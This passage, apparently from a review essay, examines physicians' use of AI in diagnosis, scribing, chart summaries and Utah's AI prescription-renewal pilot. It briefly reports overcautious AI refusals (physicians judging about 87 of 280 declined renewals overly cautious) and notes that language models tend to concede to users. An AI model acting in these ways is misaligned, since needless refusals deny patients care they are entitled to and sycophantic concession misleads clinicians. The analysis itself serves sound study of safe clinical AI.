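*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to make physicians more careful at the right moments. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for its answer to each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three language models from different families. They probably worked well here because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves,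 so the other models were unlikely to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on much the same text may make it too, and the wrong answer would still get a green light.

### Why mixed groups do better

In principle, a physician and a model with different weaknesses should do better together than either does alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this without any interaction between the two. They took 2,133 written cases, and 40,762 answers physicians had already given to them, from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They asked five language models for their five most likely diagnoses in each case, and a program combined the physicians' and models' answers using a formula.

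A diagnosis gets one point from each list that ranks it first, half a point for second place, a third for third, and so on. The program also gives more weight to sources that were more accurate on other cases. Suppose the breathless woman has a clot in her lungs, and two physicians and a model, all weighted equally, each give a list.

| | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
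| Clot in the lungs | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 1/3 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two of the three rank a wrong diagnosis first, but they choose different diseases and all three give the clot some support, so the group gets it right. If the model had ranked heart failure first, as physician A did, heart failure and the clot would have tied.

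Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in about 34% of cases, and an individual physician did so in 49%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases, but the study's figures imply that both missed it in about 24%. Some cases are hard for everyone, yet a single physician supplied the diagnosis in nearly a third of the cases that the best model missed.

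This advantage depends on people forming their opinions separately. A physician who has read the model's list will tend to repeat some of its mistakes, so the physician's vote adds little. This may partly explain why the combination beat the model in Zöller's calculations but not in the trials where physicians worked with the model's output. The advantage has probably also shrunk, because Zöller and colleagues used models that are now old and found that adding physicians helped the weakest models most.

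### What a written case leaves out

Everett and colleagues point out that clinicians normally have to gather the facts themselves, by taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests. In their trial, they assumed this work was already done and did not assess it. A write-up of the breathless woman's case, done after her clot was found, will include her flight from Australia. In the clinic, she mentions the flight on her way out, and a model can use this fact only if somebody types it in.

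Written cases also tend to be difficult and to have a known answer, whereas many patients in general practice have something minor that gets better before anyone diagnoses it. Everett's physicians could spend more than ten minutes on each case, with no patient in the room and no one waiting outside. The markers had a fixed answer only for the final diagnosis and used their own judgement for the rest. The answers to written cases also do not affect any patient's health.

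Simulated consultations are somewhat closer to practice. In a study of a real-time diagnostic copilot, an AI followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still asking questions. The researchers also found a sign of over-reliance.

### A trial with patient outcomes

The strongest evidence from ordinary care comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a program called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The program used GPT-4o to read the notes as the officer typed them. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for minor issues and red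 for serious concerns, with suggestions the officer could use or ignore.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. These figures need adjusting because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the other. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

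The trial also could not rule out a modest effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic when 98% of patients did well anyway. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were about 70% higher in the AI group, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that care improved, but the experts were judging what the officers had written, and the officers could copy the program's suggestions into their notes. The trial found no difference in some specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or newly diagnosing high blood pressure.

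The main problem here appears to have been that the officers relied too little on the program. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red light and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. An earlier review of 1,469 records from the same network, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. Officers in the same clinic can therefore rely on the program too little in some visits and too much in others.

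*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in which the AI took patients' histories, also found no sign that physicians were copying the AI's text wholesale. Automation bias may therefore be weaker with real patients than in written cases, although the text can still influence physicians who don't copy it.

### Better scores and shared judgement

The trials with a comparison group make it possible to answer the removal question on average. Everett's physicians earned 75% of the points without AI, so most of what they wrote did not depend on it. In the AI-second group, the question can also be answered case by case, because the physicians recorded their own answers before they saw the model's assessment. When the AI goes first, there is no record of the physician's unaided answer. In the AI-second group, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose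 in 52 cases after the physicians saw the assessment, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In the 52, the physician had not found the better answer alone, at least not in the time available.

A higher score does not show that the AI was part of the judgement, since a good night's sleep might raise scores too. It depends on what the conclusion rests on. Suppose two physicians both write "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" after the model suggests it. The first checks the case, sees that the disease would explain the sinus trouble, the failing kidneys and an antibody result, and could now defend the diagnosis without the model. The second writes it down because it was at the top of the model's list. For the first physician, the suggestion was only a cause of the diagnosis, as a reminder to consider the disease would have been. For the second, it is the ground for the diagnosis, which makes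 the AI epistemically constitutive in the weaker sense. Both could get the same marks, even for giving evidence for and against the diagnosis, because the second physician could copy that evidence from the model's answer. Asking both to defend the diagnosis the next day, without the model, would distinguish them better.

A case from the Kenyan clinics resembles the first physician's. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her and says that without it the child would have gone home undiagnosed. Yet the diagnosis rests on what she heard and what the specialist found, just as a diagnosis after a flagged heart tracing rests on the ultrasound scan.

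The AI may still have framed the judgement by putting heart disease among the possibilities. AI can also frame a judgement without naming a diagnosis. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they planned treatment for patients with sepsis. Different displays showed them unusual features of the case, what other physicians had done, or a recommended plan. Some of it helped them resolve a contradiction, some led them to consider alternatives, and some moved them towards a particular plan. Asking only whether physicians accept or reject the AI's advice would miss much of this influence.

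In a written case, a physician can recover from a bad initial list of diagnoses. If the model's five diagnoses leave out a clot in the lungs, the physician can still read about the flight. At the start of a real visit, the physician has yet to gather the facts, and their questions depend on which diseases they have in mind. A physician who begins with the model's list may ask the breathless woman about her smoking and blood pressure but not about travel, and so miss the one fact that could have led them to correct the list.

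## When the AI takes the history or writes the record

In the written cases that physicians solved with a language model, someone had already gathered the facts. AI systems now do part of that work too. They write up consultations, summarize old records, interview patients and, in the US state of Utah, assess whether patients' prescriptions can be renewed. Physicians who use AI to write up a visit were present for it, but those who oversee the Utah program do not examine the patients and may eventually not review most cases.

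Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, as with the flight omitted in the breathless woman's case. A reader may question a penicillin allergy recorded in error, but nothing in the note would alert them to a real allergy that was left out.

### Scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between physician and patient, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out the clinical details and writes a note, often under the four SOAP headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (findings and test results), assessment (the likely diagnosis) and plan. The physician corrects the draft and files it in the patient's record.

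AI scribes are attractive because they could reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. Ursin and Salloch, in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026), cite estimates that clinicians spend up to half of their shifts at a computer, and up to half of that time on documentation. They also cite a study in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but note that prospective controlled research is still missing. In polls by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, use of scribes rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025.

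Errors can enter at every step. Speech recognition does worse with strong accents and speech impairments, and the program may attribute a husband's remark to his wife. The language model may drop a symptom or add a standard passage, such as normal findings from a lung examination that nobody performed. Ursin and Salloch call such additions "hallucinated compliance". They are particularly harmful because they make a record look more complete than it is.

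A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), compared notes that an AI and clinicians wrote after text conversations with actors playing patients. The rate of confabulation, meaning made-up or misremembered details, was 12.5% for the AI, 21% for physicians early in their careers, and 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI did no worse than the clinicians on this measure, but the conversations were typed, so the AI could not mishear anything, and the clinicians had no training in this way of working. In one case, the AI also missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

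Ursin and Salloch argue that an AI scribe is an "epistemic agent" rather than a transcriber, meaning that it takes part in producing knowledge and controls which beliefs people form. It selects from what people said, rearranges it and puts it into clinical language, and later clinicians base their decisions on the result. They accept that a scribe has no intentions and is not an independent knower, and they trace its influence to the choices of its designers and users.

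An AI scribe is more than a recording device because it decides what is clinically relevant, a step in clinical reasoning that the physician would otherwise take. The argument doesn't require calling the scribe an "agent". Selecting things isn't enough to make something an agent, since a sieve also selects, though only by size. "Controls" is also too strong, because the physician can rewrite the scribe's draft.

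Companies advertise that their scribes keep only the useful parts of a conversation. Ursin and Salloch report the objection of Gordon Schiff, a primary care physician, that small talk helps physicians understand how a patient lives. They answer that physicians have always left pleasantries out of their notes, and worry more that people will talk differently when a machine is recording. Their answer is fair, but the breathless woman's remark about flying home from Australia sounds like small talk unless the listener thinks of a blood clot. A physician who thinks of a clot will write the remark down, while a program that sorts by topic may discard it.

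Some physicians also worry that writing the note is part of the thinking. People often notice gaps in their reasoning when they put it into sentences, and a physician who only edits may lose that opportunity. But a physician who isn't typing can listen better and has more energy for the diagnosis. Ursin and Salloch suggest a sensible compromise in which the program asks the physician to confirm or refine the main conclusions instead of filling them in itself.

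The scribe has very little influence on how the physician who was in the room sees the case. That physician heard about the flight, could have written the note without help, and can check the draft against memory, at least if they do so soon after the visit. A colleague who sees the woman a week later has only the note. The recording would reveal an omission, but some companies delete it. Ursin and Salloch propose keeping it for a limited "contestability window", with the patient's consent, so that people can verify the note. But this would create a store of intimate conversations that hackers might steal and lawyers might demand.

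### One missing line in a long chart

Long records pose a different problem, because the physician may not have been involved in the events they describe. Here is an invented chart for a 58-year-old man.

| Year | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Broken wrist, healed well |
| 2009 | Wife reports that for a week he slept two hours a night, talked without stopping and bought two cars; back to normal without treatment |
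| 2015 | High blood pressure; started tablets |
| 2019 | Depression; recovered on sertraline, an antidepressant, and later stopped it |
| 2023 | Arthritis in the right knee |

An AI condenses this to "Man of 58 with high blood pressure, knee arthritis and one earlier episode of depression, which responded to sertraline." Everything in the summary is true. He now reports two months of low mood, so the physician diagnoses a second episode of depression and prescribes sertraline again.

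The physician would have suspected bipolar disorder if they had seen the 2009 entry. In bipolar disorder, periods of depression alternate with periods of abnormally high energy. An antidepressant taken alone can trigger another high-energy period, so the treatment might well be different. The physician reasoned correctly from the summary, but the chart supports a different diagnosis.

The omission is understandable because the entry is old, names no disease and led to no treatment. In a summary for a knee surgeon, leaving it out might even be right. Whether an entry matters depends on the clinical question, which may not be available to a program that summarises the chart before the visit. Giving the program the reason for the visit should help, provided it can connect a week without sleep with a low mood 17 years later.

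Linking each statement in a summary to its source helps the physician catch invented statements, but not omissions. The physician could follow every link in this summary, find every statement correct, and still not see the 2009 entry it left out. Finding that entry requires reading the whole chart, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The physician can also ask the man whether he has ever had a spell of unusual energy, which is good practice before prescribing an antidepressant. He may say no, since his wife was the one who thought something was wrong.

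So the answer to the removal question is yes for a physician with time to read five lines, and much less clear for one with twenty years of records and ten minutes. Without the summary, a physician that short of time would often just glance at the latest few entries, and so would also miss the 2009 entry. A good summary may therefore improve on what physicians do now, even though it strongly frames the judgement. Because the diagnosis of ordinary depression depends on there being no earlier high, the program's choice of what to include is part of what makes the diagnosis look justified.

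### When the AI interviews the patient

In the Google study, the AI also asked the questions. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that holds diagnostic conversations by text. For this study, the researchers built a version, g-AMIE (the "g" stands for guardrails), that had to take the patient's history without giving a diagnosis or personal advice. A second program screened each reply for such advice before the patient saw it.

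g-AMIE first asks the patient general questions until it can draw up a preliminary list of diagnoses. It then asks more targeted questions to decide between them. Finally, it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct or add to it, and explains that a physician will review the conversation. After the interview, it writes a SOAP note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

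The physician reviews the case later on a screen showing the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Under this design, the physician remains accountable for the decision without having met the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the results without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated them.

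| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

The first row comes from an automatic comparison with the intended diagnosis, and the second and fourth come from the independent physicians. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier study.

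The comparison favors the AI. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go along, but those in the study had to avoid doing this, in typed conversations and without practice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. It is still a good test of what a supervising physician adds, because the reviewers did the same job for all three groups.

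The reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13, so in this study a physician's signature did not mean that the review had improved the diagnosis. Some of this may reflect disagreement about what a note is for. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for its list of diagnoses, and the raters may have wanted those reasons. Reviewers also made useful changes, such as adding tests or sending a patient for more urgent care.

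According to interviews and a closer look at the edits, the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations, which they could find by comparing the note with the transcript. But a question that g-AMIE never asked does not appear in either. The cases came with a checklist of warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, against 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. No sensible clinician would ask about all of them, so the missing 36% is not an error rate. Still, a reviewer who reads a complete and accurate transcript may lack a fact that would change the diagnosis.

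The second stage of the interview makes this harder to spot, because g-AMIE's questions, like a physician's, depend on the diagnoses already on its list. A transcript that supports heart failure is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and the breathless woman's physician hasn't seen her ankles. But g-AMIE ends by inviting her to add anything else, and she might not get that chance to mention the flight in a hurried consultation.

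The physician could have interviewed the patient instead of using g-AMIE. The physician can check the note against the transcript, but needs another consultation to check the transcript with the patient. Several reviewers wanted easier ways to contact the patient, which seems more useful than a better editing screen.

None of these patients was ill. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the history-taking trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's output wholesale. But physicians who write every word themselves can still miss information the chatbot failed to ask about.

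### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The company Doctronic has a chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a trial period. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the agreement's signing to October 2025 and its public announcement to January 2026.

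The program covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the program has to pass it to a physician.

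Physicians' part in the process shrinks over three phases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that in phase one a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, in phase two a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in phase three physicians review only a random sample. Healthesystems puts phase one at 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would mean that most patients lose individual review one phase earlier.

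These are small numbers for detecting rare harm. Even if none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of patients. A good record in phase one would also be partly due to the physicians, since they can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient.

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first physician, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with about 655 of those and wanted more information on the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and would have approved about 43, leaving 22 that neither physician approved. The AI declined to renew the remaining 280, and physicians considered about 87 of those decisions overly cautious.

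Doctronic can thus report that at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But seeking a second opinion only on rejected renewals can raise that figure and never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, more usefully reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

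Agreement is limited in a more basic way here, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI had no record of it, the AI and both physicians could agree and all be wrong. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the program is safe to use independently. It added that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

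The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) shows what information the program may lack. A record of dispensed medicines lists what the patient collected from pharmacies. A full medical record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital letter stopping the medicine. It could also include a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone renewing an antidepressant. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their medical records or have a free video appointment, without making either compulsory. It reasoned that a requirement would exclude many people the program might help, since perhaps a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

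In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason in phase one, but it won't hold in phase three, when only the AI will judge most renewals. For those renewals, it makes little sense to ask whether the AI is part of the physician's judgement. The only physician involved will be the one who originally chose the medicine, perhaps years earlier, when the patient's kidneys were still healthy.

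The agreement leaves most of the risk with the company. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for running the program, preserves all of injured patients' legal remedies, and requires the company to protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims. Doctronic's own terms of service, however, denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office asked that the malpractice disclaimer be removed and that the cap not apply to renewals, because Doctronic was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". That description conflicts with the instrumental view, which holds that such a program only supplies information.

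The state's slides list updated liability terms among the improvements since then, but TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts haven't settled such questions, mostly because they haven't been asked to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

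Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal. The original 12-month term would have ended in October 2026, but that month Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among four AI pilots in the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots with other companies, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription does not rest on a physician's earlier decision, so the AI's account of the patient will matter even more.

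### Filters before AI

An obvious objection is that physicians have always relied on facts filtered through nurses, residents (physicians in training) and referral letters, and medicine has still worked. Utah's AI office makes a similar argument, pointing out that emergency physicians often prescribe without a full record, busy clinics approve prescription renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency supply of a regular medicine without asking the prescriber.

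This argument shows that filtering by itself is nothing new, so anyone who objects to AI because it is selective has to object to residents too. The Google study gives the argument some support, because the human interviewers asked about fewer warning signs than the AI did and confabulated at least as often.

The comparison between a resident and an AI scribe is weaker when a physician needs to recover a detail left out of the notes, because the physician can question the resident. The resident may remember the flight even though it never reached the notes, or can go back to the bedside and ask. Over the months, a senior physician also learns that a particular resident is thorough about hearts and careless about medicines. If the scribe's company has deleted the recording, the physician can't go back to the scribe for what it left out.

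The Office acknowledges a similar gap in its comparison with emergency prescribing. An emergency physician who lacks the record can see the patient in person, and a pharmacist may know the customer, but a text conversation provides neither advantage. Emergency prescriptions are also usually for short treatments, while Doctronic renews medicines for chronic illness, where changes over months matter most. The Office relies instead on excluding medicines that need regular blood tests, which removes some of the most dangerous omissions but not, for example, an unreported pregnancy.

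AI can also preserve the facts better than people do. A resident's memory fades within days, but a stored transcript keeps the exact words, and a physician can search it for "flight" or "Australia" a year later. g-AMIE's reviewers used such a transcript to correct mistakes that would have been hard to catch in a colleague's oral report. Whether an AI filter is worse than a human one therefore depends largely on the hospital keeping the original transcript and giving physicians access to it.

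AI also usually adds a filter, and sometimes several, to existing ones such as the nurse and the referral letter. If each step preserves 95% of the facts that matter, three steps in a row preserve about 86%. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out the breathless woman's flight, a second program summarises the scribe's note, and a third drafts a referral letter from the summary. A specialist who compares the three documents will find no mention of travel in any of them and may take this as confirmation that she has not travelled, although the summary and the letter are both based on the scribe's note.

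## What a physician should do when the AI disagrees

A physician can see when an AI disagrees about a diagnosis, but may never learn that it left a fact out of a note. Such a disagreement can also correct a physician's mistake when the AI is right. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, yet physicians do not know how to use output that conflicts with what they already believe.

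Medical students and practising physicians lean different ways. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement about a treatment should prevail over that of a well-tested, accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should prevail. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners descriptions of invented patients and the output of a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the practitioners gave the calculator as much weight as their own judgement, and its influence did not shrink much when the two conflicted. The students were stating a principle about treatment and the practitioners were judging cancer risk, so the same person could hold both attitudes.

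Suppose the breathless woman goes to an emergency department. Her physician thinks her heart explains everything and concludes that she has no clot in her lungs. A program that has processed her records and test results flags a clot.

### Splitting the difference

Philosophers call it peer disagreement when two people who are equally good at judging a question and have the same evidence reach different answers. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* sets out the main views about what they should do. On the equal weight view, each should move halfway toward the other's answer. If one physician puts the probability of a disease at 30% and an equally good colleague puts it at 70%, both should settle on 50%. On the steadfast view, each can reasonably keep their original opinion, because a peer's disagreement alone does not oblige them to change it.

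Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, call the AI version of this the peer model. In one form of it, the physician and the AI each give a probability for every possible diagnosis, and the physician works from the average. This treats the AI as a fellow judge, though it need not reason like a physician to be one. Mishra distinguishes peers who are equally good at reasoning from peers who are equally often right, and a program could be a peer in accuracy alone.

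Grote and Berens raised an early doubt about this model in 2020. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes their case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. The dermatologist cannot find out how the algorithm reached its result, so cannot tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens still thought deferring to the algorithm could be reasonable, since it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That is a reason to take the algorithm seriously in general, but it doesn't help the dermatologist decide whether it is wrong about this lesion.

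Averaging also wastes information about which cases the physician and the algorithm each judge better. Grote and Keeling imagine a physician who judges pain from knee X-rays correctly for 90% of White patients and 70% of Black patients, and an algorithm with the opposite pattern. They estimate that averaging would give 80% for both groups. It might do better, because averaging two scores can cancel out some of the errors in each. If the physician instead deferred only when she was unsure and the algorithm's confidence was high, accuracy could reach about 90% for both groups. This works only if the physician's and the algorithm's confidence ratings reliably indicate which of them is likely to be wrong.

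### Treating the output as a test result

The physician could also treat the AI's output as evidence, like a blood test result, and ask how much it should change the probability of a clot. Suppose that 10% of patients like this woman have one. Her physician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the AI has 90% on both. The figures are invented but not far from the pooled results of older imaging studies that Mishra cites, in which clinicians had a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 88.1%, and AI had 88.6% and 93.9%.

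Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a clot and 900 do not. The physician rules out a clot in 20 of the 100 and 810 of the 900, so a patient the physician clears has a 2.4% chance of a clot (20 out of 830). If the AI's errors are unrelated to the physician's, it flags 18 of those 20 patients and 81 of those 810. A cleared patient whom the AI flags then has an 18% chance of a clot (18 out of 99).

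| Physician's answer | AI's output | Patients per 1,000 | With a clot | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 81 | 72 | 89% |
| Yes | No | 89 | 8 | 9% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 18 | 18% |
| No | No | 731 | 2 | 0.3% |

The AI is more accurate than the physician, but when it flags a clot and the physician says there isn't one, the physician is right about four times in five. Clots are uncommon, so most flags among patients whom the physician has cleared are false alarms. Always believing the AI would therefore give the wrong answer in most of these cases. But the physician can still have good reason to order a CT scan, because an 18% chance of a clot that could kill the patient is too high to ignore. The flag is then part of the justification for the scan, as it was with the heart tracings.

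Averaging gives different numbers. The AI's flag alone would put the chance of a clot at 50%, and averaging that with 2.4% gives about 26%. The gap is larger when physician and AI agree. If both say yes, their separate estimates of 47% and 50% average to about 49%, while the table gives 89%. Averaging makes sense when two judges have drawn conclusions from the same facts in much the same way, because the second adds little by agreeing with the first. It doesn't suit two tests with unrelated errors, because each then adds a lot of information to the other.

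### When both make the same mistakes

In practice, the physician's and the AI's errors are likely to be partly related. Swollen ankles and high blood pressure, for example, may point both towards the heart. The AI's 90% sensitivity is an average over everyone with a clot, but the 20 patients whose clots the physician missed tend to be the hard cases. If all ten of the AI's misses are among those 20, it flags ten of them instead of 18, along with the same 81 patients who have no clot. Its flag then raises the probability of a clot from 2.4% to only 11%.

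Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If half of the AI's 90 false alarms concern patients whom the physician also wrongly suspects, only 45 remain among the patients the physician cleared, and a flagged patient in that group again has an 18% chance of a clot (10 out of 55). But the overlapping errors make agreement less reliable. When both say yes, the chance of a clot is now 64% instead of 89%, and both miss ten clots per 1,000 patients instead of two. Overlapping errors also limit what mixed groups of physicians and language models can achieve, but here they do further harm because nobody has a reason to look again when the physician and the AI agree.

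### Sending disagreements to another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts their own, but no further steps are necessary if it agrees.

Kempt and Nagel base the rule on how physicians consult each other. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel think an AI cannot take part in such an exchange. Methods that try to explain its output leave the physician to interpret the result, and the physician may read their own assumptions into it. So the physician cannot responsibly ignore the AI or settle the disagreement by arguing with it. In Kempt and Nagel's view, the AI's agreement counts as support for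 the physician's judgement, but only another human can resolve a disagreement.

They compare this to a colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and then dies before the physician can discuss it with them. They say the physician could not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. Their argument is right about responsibility but less convincing about evidence. A pathologist's report is just as informative after the pathologist dies, and a physician would be wrong to disregard it.

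The argument also applies less well to language models, which can answer questions. Their stated reasons can help settle a disagreement even if those reasons did not produce the answer. If the model points to the woman's flight from Australia, her physician can ask her about it, whatever led the model to bring it up. The physician should be more careful when the model concedes, because language models tend to agree with their users. If the model stops suggesting a clot after two objections, that is little reason for the physician to stop considering one.

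With the figures in the table, the physician and AI disagree about 188 patients in 1,000, so the rule requires a second opinion for those patients rather than all 1,000. Suppose that the second physician is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors and has the final word. Together, the two physicians and the AI would find 93 of the 100 clots, compared with 80 for the first physician alone, and would wrongly suspect a clot in 25 patients instead of 90. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because two physicians with similar training will often make the same mistake.

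The extra work for physicians depends heavily on how often the AI raises false alarms. If its specificity were 70% instead of 90%, a third of all cases would need another physician. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One dermatologist described switching off a program that marks changes in the skin "because it circles so many things."

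Grote and Keeling describe a less demanding version, in which the AI raises a flag only when the physician's diagnosis is missing from its own list of plausible ones. This would catch wild mistakes, and they think it would help students and junior physicians most. It would not help the breathless woman, because heart failure belongs on any sensible list of diagnoses for her, whether or not she has a clot.

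Kempt and Nagel's rule also assumes that the physician makes a diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they expect some physicians to look at the AI's diagnosis and then work backwards to one that fits it. They suggest either a system that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis or an appeal to professional ethics. The system seems safer, since a physician who wants to avoid calling a colleague at night has a motive to agree with the AI.

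### Is agreement safe?

Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so physicians should also have to justify agreeing with the AI. In a later paper with Pozzi, they add that the physician and the AI may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Such a "false confirmation" makes the physician more confident in a mistake.

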